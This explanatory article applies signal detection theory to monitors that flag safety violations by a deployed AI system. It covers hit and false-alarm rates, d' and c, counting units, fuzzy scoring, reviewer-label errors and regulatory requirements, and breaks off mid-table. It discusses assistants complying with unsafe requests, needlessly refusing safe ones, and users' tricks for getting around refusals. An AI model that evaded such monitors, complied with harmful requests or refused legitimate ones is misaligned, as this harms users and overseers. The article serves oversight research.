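# Using signal detection theory to check whether a deployed AI system still meets a safety standard

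## What signal detection theory measures in a deployed AI system

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, such as whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft or a shadow on a scan is a tumour. It separates how well a detector distinguishes the two kinds of case from how much evidence it requires to answer yes. Both affect the number of errors, so an error count alone can't show which one caused them.

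A company that runs an AI system under a safety standard constantly makes decisions of this kind. The standard forbids certain events, called violations, such as giving a user instructions for a weapon. Nobody can read every conversation, so a monitor, which is either an automated classifier or a language model acting as a judge, flags those that appear to contain violations. The monitor misses some violations and flags some conversations that contain none. The company's safety staff, an outside auditor or a regulator must then work out from the flags whether the violation rate is still within the limit, meaning the highest rate the standard allows. This is harder when the system serves several groups of users, and harder still when the traffic, the monitor or the system itself changes from month to month. Researchers in different fields have tested the individual steps of such an assessment,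 but no published deployment appears to combine them all.

The mathematics comes from radar. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) describes an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Psychologists already had a similar problem. In 1860, Gustav Fechner had proposed that the same weight feels a little heavier or lighter each time a person lifts it, because of random noise in the nervous system. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains that people's errors therefore carry information about how well they can tell two weights apart. Wilson Tanner and John Swets brought the yes-or-no version of the problem into psychology in 1954, and David Green and Swets published the standard book in 1966. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) reports that one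 citation index listed over 2,000 references to the book by the end of the century.

### Evidence, threshold and the four outcomes

A hypothetical assistant handles 1,000,000 conversations a month. Its safety standard allows violations in at most 0.5% of them, or 5,000. At launch, the base rate, which is the true share of conversations that contain a violation, is 0.2%, or 2,000 a month.

For each conversation, the monitor has some amount of evidence of a violation. Sometimes this evidence is visible, as when a classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1. Stanislaw and Todorov give the parallel case of a psychologist who totals a behaviour checklist and diagnoses attention deficit disorder at a score of 10 or more. When a language-model judge returns only "violation" or "no violation", the theory assumes an unobserved quantity of evidence, like the feeling of familiarity when a witness looks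 at a face. The calculations work in either case because they require only the pattern of right and wrong answers.

When the month's conversations are plotted by how much evidence of a violation each one carries, the harmless ones form a large hump at the low end. Its tail runs upward because some harmless conversations look worse than they are, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses or a novelist plotting a poisoning. The violations form a much smaller hump further up, with a tail running downward because some users wrap a dangerous request in bland language. The humps overlap, so no threshold sorts every conversation correctly. The monitor still needs one, and it flags every conversation with evidence above it. The literature mostly calls this threshold the criterion, or speaks of response bias.

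Suppose the monitor flags 80% of violations and 1% of everything else. The month then looks like this:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 1,600 hits | 400 misses | 2,000 |
| Not a violation | 9,980 false alarms | 988,020 correct rejections | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,580 | 988,420 | 1,000,000 |

The hit rate, H, is the share of violations that the monitor flags (1,600 of 2,000). The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-violations that it flags (9,980 of 998,000). Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how common violations are. The flag rate and precision combine both rows, so they do depend on it. The flag rate is the share of all conversations that the monitor flags (1.16%), and precision is the share of flags that are correct (1,600 of 11,580, or 14%).

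A test of the monitor needs cases from both rows of the table. Wixted imagines a memory test that shows a person only the 25 faces they have already studied. Someone with total amnesia could get a perfect score by saying "yes, I saw this one" to every face. Similarly, if a company tests its monitor only on known violations, a monitor that flags everything will get a perfect score. Filling in the table also requires a reference label for each case, which is a verdict the assessor can treat as correct, usually from careful human review. In a real deployment, only a small sample of conversations will ever have one.

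### Discrimination and threshold as numbers

If the company lowers the threshold, the monitor catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces both. Moving the threshold doesn't change how well the monitor can tell violations from the rest, which depends on how far apart the two humps are and how wide they are. Signal detection theory measures this ability as the distance between the middles of the humps in standard deviations, a measure of their width. This distance is called discrimination, or sensitivity in much of the literature, and is written d' (pronounced "d-prime").

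The calculation uses one conversion, written z. Picture a bell-shaped normal curve with its middle at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then z(p) is the point on the axis with a share p of the curve to its left: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Any spreadsheet has a function for it. With H and F in hand,

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where c is the position of the threshold. Both formulas follow from the picture. Put the middle of the non-violation hump at 0, so that the middle of the violation hump lies at d', and call the cut-off t. A share F of the non-violations lies above t, which means t = −z(F). A share H of the violations lies above t, which means t = d' − z(H). Setting the two expressions equal gives d'. The number c is the same cut-off measured from the halfway point between the humps, so c = t − d'/2.

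For the invented monitor, z(80%) = 0.842 and z(1%) = −2.326, so d' = 3.17 and c = 0.74. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for harmless conversations and 0.74 above the halfway point between the means of the two distributions. A positive c means the detector is biased toward "no", a negative c means it is biased toward "yes", and a c of zero means it has no bias.

Slide the threshold along its whole range, leave the humps where they are, and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each position. The result is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. Three points on this monitor's curve, all with d' = 3.17:

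| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | c | Flags a month | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 53% | 1.51 | 2,060 | 52% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.74 | 11,580 | 14% |
| 5% | 94% | 0.06 | 51,772 | 3.6% |

The top and bottom rows could be mistaken for two different products. Choosing among the rows means weighing missed violations against wasted reviews, which Scurich, John and Burns call "an inherently subjective value judgment" in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*. The area under the curve summarizes discrimination across all thresholds. Here it is 0.987, which means that a randomly drawn violation carries more evidence than a randomly drawn harmless conversation 98.7% of the time. A detector that cannot tell violations from harmless conversations scores 0.5.

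The invented monitor's d' of 3.17 is high compared with published values for other tests. Scurich and colleagues reproduce a list of these values: 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying a face, 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer, and 1.5 to 2.3 for polygraphs in one source and 2.7 in another. They put common diagnostic tests between 1 and 2 and add that values of 3 or more are rare. But d' always depends on the cases, and a monitor will score well if it mostly has to make easy distinctions, such as between weapon recipes and cake recipes.

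The percentage of correct answers doesn't separate the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from a tendency to say yes or no. Wixted compares a person with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% with another whose rates are 98% and 50%. Both have a d' of about 2, but the second says yes more often. On equal numbers of old and new faces, the first gets 84% right and the second 74%, which wrongly suggests that the second has a worse memory. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for language models on a test of when to call an outside tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (the average of the rates correct on each kind of case), at 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The two models need opposite corrections,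 which can't be seen from their accuracy figures.

Real monitors differ in the same way. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of safety risks in AI agents that keep a memory, the judge was the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5, and its verdicts on 855 responses from memory-equipped agents went through a comparison with human labels. There were 175 hits, 2 misses, 112 false alarms and 566 correct rejections. Those counts give H = 99%, F = 17%, d' = 3.25 and c = −0.65. So this judge separates cases about as well as the invented monitor and has the opposite habit, flagging at the slightest suspicion. (With only two misses in the table, the hit rate and d' are rough.)

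### Three detectors in one deployment

The same two numbers can describe the assistant, the monitor and the assessor, so it is easy to attribute a figure to the wrong one.

| Detector | Question | Hit | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Refuse this request? | Refuses an unsafe request | Complies with an unsafe request | Refuses a safe request |
| Monitor | Flag this conversation? | Flags a violation | Lets a violation pass | Flags a harmless conversation |
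| Assessor | Declare a breach this month? | Declares a breach when the rate is above the limit | Finds that the standard holds when the rate is above the limit | Declares a breach when the rate is within the limit |

Most of the recent work that applies the theory to AI safety is about the assistant's row. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator puts before a conversation. Discrimination (d') ranged from 0.98 to 4.08. The top figure, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes from a sample of at most 30 requests, so the ranking deserves little weight. The evidence for an effect of the prompts is stronger. The average c was 0.30 under prompts that put refusal first and 0.55 under prompts that put answering first, and all 13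 models had a lower c under the refusal-first prompts. Rewriting vague prompts as explicit ones with a fallback rule lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 and barely changed d' (2.36 and 2.41). An operator who rewrites a prompt this way should therefore expect the model to refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe.

A new model version can also shift c while barely changing d'. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out, found that c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 between two DeepSeek releases, while d' rose only from 1.27 to 1.32. The newer model acted more readily but was little better at distinguishing tasks it should carry out from those it should not. Both c and d' changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

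The separation between discrimination and c is only approximate in practice. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were AI-written, and raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% shifted c by 1.19 on average. Discrimination should not have changed, but it shifted by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. That change is small enough for the two-number description to remain useful.

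The sign of c also needs careful interpretation because it depends on which response counts as "yes". A positive c indicates a lean toward acting in *AgentAbstain*, where "yes" means abstaining, but a reluctance to act in the work of Dong and colleagues, where "yes" means acting. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids this confusion by calling c the refusal threshold and stating that a lower value means more refusals.

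When the assistant complies with an unsafe request, its miss is usually also a violation for the monitor to detect. But the assistant's errors and violations don't always coincide. An assistant can leak a stranger's home address while answering a safe request, and a needless refusal annoys the user without breaking a standard on harmful help. Refusal statistics therefore can't be used as the violation rate. The monitor can also be a person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a signal detection task and lists poor interfaces, short viewing times and gaps in training among the things that stop people from noticing the cues.

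The assessor judges a whole month of traffic at a time, and the signal is a violation rate above the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a test for this kind of decision, in which the question is whether a language model's unsafe-response rate is above a target. The test uses one random sample of responses with both true labels and a judge's labels, and another with only the judge's labels. An assessor who gives twelve verdicts a year has too few to estimate hit and false-alarm rates by counting, and has to calculate those rates from the size and quality of the samples.

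An assessor can be very reliable even with a mediocre monitor. At the limit of 5,000 violations, the invented monitor would raise 13,950 flags, 2,370 more than at launch, while chance moves the monthly count by only about a hundred. An assessor who knew the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F exactly would easily detect a rise that large, even though the monitor misses one violation in five. Most of the practical difficulty arises because nobody knows H and F exactly.

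### Why accuracy and flag counts mislead when violations are rare

The invented monitor gives the right answer on 989,620 of 1,000,000 conversations, an accuracy of 98.96%. A monitor that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.8%. Accuracy also barely changes when violations become more common. If they rose from 2,000 to the limit of 5,000, accuracy would fall from 98.96% to 98.91%, a drop too small to stand out on a dashboard.

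Flag counts are misleading in a different way. The monitor flags 1.16% of conversations, over twice the limit, in a month when the true violation rate is less than half the limit, so anyone who treats flags as violations will report a breach that hasn't happened. Even with no violations, the monitor would flag 10,000 conversations. If violations rose by 150%, from 2,000 to 5,000, flags would rise by only 20%. Flags would rise just as much with no additional violations if the monitor's false-alarm rate increased from 1% to about 1.24%.

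This happens because there are 499 harmless conversations for every violation, so 1% of the harmless ones far outnumbers 80% of the violations. Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, works through the same arithmetic for an imaginary air-cargo scanner. Of 10,100 items, 100 contain explosives. The scanner catches 90 of them and wrongly alarms on 500 other items. Its developers see a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate, but only 15% of the alarms its operators hear are correct. Operators stop listening to such alarms. Cazares describes a US warship off Bahrain in 1987 whose audible radar warning had been switched off because the beeping was a nuisance. An Iraqi jet attacked the ship, and 37 sailors died.

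A detector with low precision can still be useful. Cazares sends only the 590 suspect items through a slower second scanner. Threats make up 15% of the items it scans, up from 1% in the first scan, and 88 of its 108 alarms are real, a precision of 81%. Human review of a monitor's flags works on the same principle.

Precision also depends on how common unsafe responses are, so a figure measured on a test set does not carry over to live traffic. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, 61% of the Claude judge's flags were correct on a test set where humans had labelled 21% of responses unsafe. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about 1.2% of its flags would be correct on the invented assistant's traffic, where unsafe responses are rarer.

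Even if reviewers judged all 11,580 flags correctly, they would confirm only 1,600 violations and might report a rate of 0.16%. The true rate is 0.2%, because reviewers never see the 400 violations that weren't flagged.

### What the method takes for granted

All of these calculations rest on assumptions that a live system may break:

- The reference labels are right, so that every hit, miss and false alarm in the test data is what it appears to be.
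- The evidence distributions stay where they were, meaning that this month's violations and harmless conversations look to the monitor like the ones on which the assessor measured H and F.
- The threshold stays fixed for the whole period, including any hidden threshold inside a language-model judge.
- For d' and c in particular, both humps are normal curves of equal spread, which, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, yes-or-no answers alone cannot confirm.
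- The assessor knows the base rate whenever a calculation runs from H and F to precision or to an expected number of flags, although in a live system the base rate is the very thing the assessor is trying to find out.

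## Turning a safety standard into events that can be counted

The hypothetical assistant's standard allows violations in at most 0.5% of its conversations each month. That wording depends on what counts as a violation, what unit to count, how long a period to cover, how high to set the limit, and whether the limit applies to all traffic together or to each context separately. The company should put these choices in writing before it measures anything. Otherwise an assessor who has already seen the data can pick the version that gives the preferred answer.

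Practitioners say they get little help with such choices. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that both the attendees and the literature described a lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee said. For compliance with rules, the difficulties were mostly about what to monitor. The paper sorts quotations and excerpts by theme, so it shows what worries people in the field but not how many companies have each problem.

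### Choosing the unit, the period and the limit

Reviewers need a more precise definition of a violation than "giving a user instructions for a weapon." The definition should specify how complete the instructions must be, whether freely available information counts, and whether a reply counts if a filter blocks it before the user sees it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A company that instead counts only what reaches its users will get a lower rate from the same model, sometimes much lower.

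The choice of unit matters just as much. Suppose the assistant's million conversations come from 200,000 users in 500,000 sessions, where a session is one sitting and may include several conversations. Each conversation has eight replies from the assistant on average. As before, 2,000 conversations contain a violation. Some contain more than one, for a total of 3,000 violating replies.

| Unit | Total in the month | With a violation | Rate |
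|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 8,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.04% |
| Conversation | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.20% |
| Session | 500,000 | 1,900 | 0.38% |
| User | 200,000 | 1,500 | 0.75% |

With a limit of 0.5%, the assistant passes easily if the company counts replies and fails if it counts users, although its behaviour is the same across the rows. A limit of 0.5% of replies would allow 40,000 violating replies a month.

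The right unit to count depends on the harm. Counting replies works when each bad reply does harm on its own, as with an insult. Counting conversations is better for dangerous instructions, because a user can collect them in pieces that each look harmless. For harm to the user, such as encouragement of self-harm, the share of users exposed is closest to what the standard is meant to limit.

The rate per conversation can also rise while the rate per reply stays the same. If conversations doubled in length to 16 replies at the same rate per reply, there would be 6,000 violating replies. At the same average of 1.5 per affected conversation, they would fall in 4,000 conversations, or 0.4%. Companies should therefore record the number of replies even if the limit applies to conversations.

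The monitor's hit and false-alarm rates must use the same unit as the limit, whether that is a reply or a conversation. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, its errors are independent, and one flagged reply flags the whole conversation, it will wrongly flag about 7.7% of harmless eight-reply conversations. An assessor who applied the 1% rate to conversations would mistake most of these false alarms for violations.

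The period over which violations are averaged determines how much a good month can offset a bad one. With equal traffic each month, eleven months with a violation rate of 0.2% and one at 3% average 0.43%, so the assistant would meet an annual limit of 0.5% despite a month at six times the limit. A shorter period would reveal the bad month but give the assessor fewer violations to count. Similarly, a limit on the average across contexts is weaker than the same limit on every context, because a low rate in a context with heavy traffic can offset a high rate in one with little.

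The limit is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, so no calculation can determine it. Translating the percentage into a number of events helps people make that judgement. People who would accept "0.5%" may hesitate to accept 5,000 conversations a month that contain weapon instructions.

### Why harm and needless refusal need separate limits

An assistant could meet any limit on violations by refusing every request, which would make it useless to the nurse asking about lethal doses. The standard therefore also needs to limit the share of safe requests that the assistant refuses. A single error rate combining both kinds of mistake wouldn't work, because safe requests would dominate it, just as harmless conversations dominate the monitor's accuracy.

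The Chinese standard, in force since November 2025, separates the two. Its assessment method calls for one bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and at most 5% of the second. With a sample of 300, a model whose true refusal rate on the first bank is 93% would still reach 95% by chance about one time in ten.

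In signal detection terms, the assistant needs a hit rate of at least 95% and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Since z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645, any model that meets both limits has a d' of at least 3.29. It might seem simpler to require a d' of 3.29 and leave it at that. But three very different assistants have this d':

| Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
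| 50% | 0.05% | 3.29 | 1.645 |
| 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |
| 99.95% | 50% | 3.29 | −1.645 |

The assistant in the top row complies with half of all unsafe requests, and the one in the bottom row refuses half of all safe ones. Meeting a minimum d' shows that an acceptable threshold exists but not that the assistant is using it. Operators can also move the threshold after the test. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that rewriting the system prompt can change c while barely affecting d'.

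The number of violations depends on what users ask as well as on the hit rate, so even a limit on the hit rate doesn't limit violations. Suppose an assistant refuses 95% of unsafe requests, and each one it complies with counts as a violation. If one conversation in ten contains an unsafe request, the violation rate is 0.5%, which is the limit. If more users start making such requests, the company will breach its standard even if the assistant is as good as before.

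### Violations that come in degrees

So far we have assumed that every conversation either contains a violation or doesn't. In practice, a user may get a complete weapon recipe, most of one, a vague outline or a passing technical detail. The usual solution is a hard cut-off, set by a written rule such as "enough detail for a competent person to carry out a main step". This gives a clear count, but a response that barely meets the rule counts the same as the worst violation, and one that barely misses it counts the same as a harmless answer.

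*Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) proposed an alternative that combines signal detection with fuzzy logic, in which something can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. Its main example is air traffic control. US rules define a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but controllers may treat a pair 8 miles apart as urgent when many planes are climbing and descending. The paper therefore gave each distance a degree of conflict: 1 for a collision, 0.9 at 5 miles, 0.5 at 10 miles and almost 0 at 20.

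For a monitor, let *s* be the degree to which a conversation is a violation and *r* the strength of the monitor's response, both from 0 to 1. Each conversation is then divided among the four outcomes:

hit = min(*s*, *r*)

miss = max(*s* − *r*, 0)

false alarm = max(*r* − *s*, 0)

correct rejection = min(1 − *s*, 1 − *r*)

The ideal response is exactly as strong as the violation. Any shortfall counts as a miss and any excess as a false alarm. If *s* and *r* can only be 0 or 1, the formulas give the ordinary four outcomes. To get rates for a whole set of conversations, add up the parts:

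H = sum of hits ÷ sum of *s*

F = sum of false alarms ÷ sum of (1 − *s*)

Here are five invented conversations, with *s* from human reviewers and *r* from the monitor's score:

| The assistant's answer | *s* | *r* | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete weapon instructions | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Most of the steps | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
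| A general outline | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A technical detail in a history essay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Chemistry homework | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

The second row uses values from a worked example by Parasuraman and colleagues. A strong response to a strong but not complete violation counts mostly as a hit, with a small false alarm because the response was slightly too strong. Overall, H = 2.2 ÷ 2.3 = 96% and F = 0.6 ÷ 2.7 = 22%. The usual formula gives a d' of 2.48.

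The same five conversations can also be scored with a hard cut-off. If every conversation with *s* of at least 0.5 counts as a violation and the monitor flags scores of at least 0.5, it catches both violations and wrongly flags one of the other three conversations, so H is 100% and F is 33%. Lowering the cut-off for violations to 0.4 makes the general outline a violation too, which reduces F to zero and leaves H at 100%. In a set this small, one borderline case can change F that much. The fuzzy calculation is less sensitive to where the cut-off is set.

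This approach also has drawbacks. Many monitors can only answer yes or no. When such a monitor flags a case with *s* = 0.6, the formulas count the flag as 0.6 of a hit and 0.4 of a false alarm, even though yes was the closest answer available. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that this can make a detector look less accurate than it is. A detector that receives more borderline cases will also score worse, so a monitor could appear weaker in one context than in another only because the first has more borderline conversations.

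Fuzzy scores cause a bigger problem when the standard limits rare events. The natural way to count violations with them is to sum *s* over all conversations. If reviewers gave each of the assistant's 998,000 harmless conversations a cautious 0.01 instead of 0, they would add 9,980 to the total, nearly twice the limit of 5,000. Ten conversations scored 0.1 would also count as much as one complete weapon recipe, which few people would accept.

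Grading by severity avoids this addition. Reviewers assign each violation a level, such as minor, serious or critical, and each level has its own limit. The company might allow 0.5% for violations of any kind, 0.05% for serious or worse ones, and ten conversations a month for critical ones. The assessor can calculate H and F separately at each level, though the figures for critical violations will be rough with few cases. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the agency's workshop findings, leaves open the question of whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk at all.

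For a verdict on compliance, hard cut-offs at several levels of severity are better, because anyone can check the count against the limit. Fuzzy measures are more useful for examining a monitor that produces scores, and they have a longer record in other fields. Masalonis and Parasuraman (2003), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, applied both the conventional and the fuzzy analysis to two studies of aircraft conflict detection, and *A signal Improvement to signal detection* (2013) takes up the same approach. Parasuraman and colleagues also describe a useful way to check a hard cut-off, by moving it and repeating the analysis. If a small move changes the verdict from compliance to breach, the assessor should report that along with the verdict. They also mention leaving out borderline cases, but this is risky for a safety monitor because those are usually the hardest cases, and the monitor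 will look better without them.

### Where reference labels come from

Reviewers need to apply the cut-off and the severity levels consistently, so they work from a written rubric that defines each violation and gives examples on both sides of the line. At least two reviewers label each case without seeing each other's labels or the monitor's. If they disagree, a more experienced person decides the final label. Repeated disagreements of the same kind usually mean that the rubric needs a clearer rule.

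The Chinese standard has similar safeguards. Labellers must pass an assessment and follow written rules, nobody may review their own labels, and at least one reviewer must approve every safety label. These requirements apply to training data, but the same precautions make sense for the labels used to test a monitor.

Even careful reviewers make mistakes, and the mistakes distort the measured H and F. Suppose a reviewer overlooks 10% of violations and wrongly marks 1% of harmless conversations as violations. The invented monitor really has an H of 80% and an F of 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. The table gives the rates that an assessor would calculate from the reviewer's labels on two different test sets, and from the labels of two such reviewers with an equally good adjudicator:

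| Test set | Who labels it | Measured H | Measured F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless conversations | One reviewer | 79% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 violations and 1,000 harmless conversations | Two reviewers and an adjudicator | 80% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 random conversations | One reviewer | 13% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 random conversations | Two reviewers and an adjudicator | 70% | 1.0% |

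In the balanced test set, the reviewer's errors mainly raise F. The reviewer labels 100 real violations as harmless, and the 80 of these that the monitor correctly flags count as false alarms. In the random sample, the errors sharply lower H instead. The reviewer finds 180 of the sample's 200 violations but also marks 998 harmless conversations as violations. The monitor correctly leaves nearly all of those unflagged, and each one counts as a miss. The measured d' falls from 3.17 to 1.2, although the monitor has not changed.

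High agreement between reviewers doesn't rule this out. Two reviewers with these error rates would agree on 98% of the random sample, because nearly all of it is obviously harmless. Yet the second reviewer would confirm only about 15% of the conversations the first had marked as violations. When violations are rare, this confirmation rate is the figure to report.

Adjudication helps most when reviewers make different mistakes, and much less when they all make the same one, for example because the rubric lacks a category for some kind of harm. Reviewers and the monitor can also miss the same violations, which, unlike independent errors, makes the monitor look better than it is. In the balanced test set, the monitor misses 200 of the 1,000 violations, so it catches 80%. If a reviewer overlooks 100 violations and all of them are among those 200, perhaps because the language is bland, the monitor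 appears to catch 800 of 900, or 89%.

### What current rules require

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor compliance, but it does not specify a maximum violation rate, a unit of counting or a minimum sample. High-risk systems include certain uses of AI in areas such as biometric identification and the administration of justice. According to the text in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow them to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

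More detail may come from the European Commission, which has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The original Act called for a binding template by February 2026, but the European Union amended it in July 2026. The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

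The Chinese standard has numerical limits, but they apply to test questions. Besides the refusal rates, at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, such as incitement to terrorism and infringement of privacy. Assessors check this with at least 1,000 questions from a bank written to cover those risks. Ordinary users ask about those risks far less often, so a 10% failure rate on the test can't be compared with a 0.5% limit on live conversations. After launch, the standard requires regular monitoring, prompt handling of safety problems and a new assessment after important updates, but it sets no maximum rate of violations in live traffic.

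A single event can trigger some legal duties, even in a month when the violation rate is far below the company's limit. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the infringement is widespread. The company therefore needs to track the most severe events individually as well as include them in the monthly count.

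## Measuring the monitor and setting its threshold

Once reviewers have labelled a set of conversations, the assessor runs the monitor on every one and counts its flags. Suppose the test set for the invented monitor contains 500 violations and 10,000 harmless conversations, and the monitor flags 400 of the violations and 100 of the others. Then

H = 400 ÷ 500 = 80%

F = 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1%

These are the same rates as before, so d' is again 3.17 and c is 0.74. In Excel, NORMSINV computes z, so one cell can hold the whole calculation of d'.

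These figures depend heavily on where the 500 violations came from. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes the problem in medicine. If a test set includes only the tumours that pathologists have examined, it will tend to contain advanced cases, which are easier to see on a scan. A monitor's test set has the same weakness if its violations come from user complaints. If they come from the monitor's own flags, H will be 100% however bad the monitor is.

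The test set should also exclude any conversations that staff used to write the judge's prompt or pick the threshold, because the monitor will do better on those than on live traffic. When Swets and colleagues corrected for this kind of overfitting in their work on medical images, the area under the curve fell by two or three percent.

### How precise the estimates are

Another 10,500 conversations would give slightly different rates. The usual formula for the variance of d' is

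variance of d' = H(1 − H) ÷ [N₁ × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [N₀ × φ(z(F))²]

where N₁ is the number of violations, N₀ the number of non-violations, and φ(x) the height of the normal curve at x. Each half starts with the ordinary sampling variance of a percentage. Dividing by the squared height converts it to the z scale, because a small change in a rate moves z a long way where the curve is low.

In the example, the violations contribute 0.0041 to the variance of d' and the harmless conversations contribute 0.0014, for a total of 0.0055. The standard error is the square root of that total, 0.074. The 95% interval for d' extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 3.02 to 3.31. The variance of c is a quarter of the variance of d', so the 95% interval for c runs from 0.67 to 0.81.

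About three quarters of the uncertainty in d' comes from the 500 violations. Labelling 500 more violations would narrow the interval from ±0.145 to ±0.115, while labelling 10,000 more harmless conversations would only narrow it to about ±0.135. But the assessor also needs a precise F, and the harmless conversations matter more for that. The 95% interval for F runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%, or 8,000 to 12,000 false alarms a month. A rise in violations from the launch rate to the limit would add only 2,370 flags, so the assessor can't detect it from the flag count alone with a test set this small.

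The formula also assumes that every case is independent. Suppose the 500 violations are 50 tricks for getting around the assistant's refusals, each tried ten times in nearly the same words, and the monitor catches either all ten versions of a trick or none of them. The 500 violations then provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval for d' widens to between 2.8 and 3.6.

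The formula becomes unreliable in small test sets. Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, simulated 72 combinations of discrimination, threshold and test size, 100,000 times each. With 30 cases of each kind, a true d' of 3 and a threshold half a standard deviation off centre, the formula's variance estimates averaged 2.4 times the correct value. An exact method by Jeff Miller was never off by more than 18%. It finds z for every possible number of hits and weights the results by how likely each number is. Suero and colleagues recommend Miller's method and provide a short program for it.

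The simulation's largest test had only 80 cases of each kind, so it doesn't cover sets as large as the one in the example. But with 100 misses and 100 false alarms, the simple formula should be close. The formula is less reliable for the Claude judge described earlier, which missed only two violations. It gives that judge's d' of 3.25 an interval of roughly 2.7 to 3.8.

### When the monitor makes no mistakes

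If a monitor flags all 50 violations in a small test, H is 100%, z(H) is infinite, and so is d'. Stanislaw and Todorov describe two common corrections. The loglinear correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the counts of violations and non-violations, so H becomes 50.5 ÷ 51, or 99.0%. The other correction changes only extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5 ÷ n and 1 with (n − 0.5) ÷ n, where n is the number of cases of that kind. It also gives 99.0% here.

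Stanislaw and Todorov cite simulations that favour the loglinear correction, while Suero and colleagues chose the other correction because they considered those simulations unrealistic. The loglinear correction has a practical advantage for a safety monitor because its advocates apply it to every test, whether or not a rate is extreme, so nobody has to decide when to use it. It makes almost no difference in a large test, lowering the example's d' from 3.168 to 3.164.

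Neither correction can add information that the test didn't provide. With an F of 1%, a monitor that catches 50 out of 50 violations gets a corrected d' of 4.66, and one that catches 500 out of 500 gets 5.42. The difference comes entirely from the size of the test. Reporting a lower bound on H is more honest. With no misses in 50 violations, the assessor can be 95% confident that H is at least 94%.

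### When the two humps have different widths

The formulas for d' and c assume that the two humps are equally wide. The assessor can't check this from H and F at one threshold, and so needs the monitor's scores, or at least graded answers. A judge that rates each conversation from 1 to 6 has five possible cut-offs, and each gives its own H and F.

The check is to convert each pair of rates to z(H) and z(F) and plot the first against the second. If both distributions are normal, the points lie on a straight line, called the z-ROC. Its slope, s, equals the standard deviation of the non-violations divided by that of the violations. A slope of 1 means the two distributions are equally wide, and a lower slope means the evidence for violations is more spread out, as it might be if some violations are blatant and others well disguised.

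The next table compares the invented monitor with a second one that has the same rates at its current threshold but a slope of 0.6.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, slope 1 | Hit rate, slope 0.6 | d' by the simple formula, slope 0.6 |
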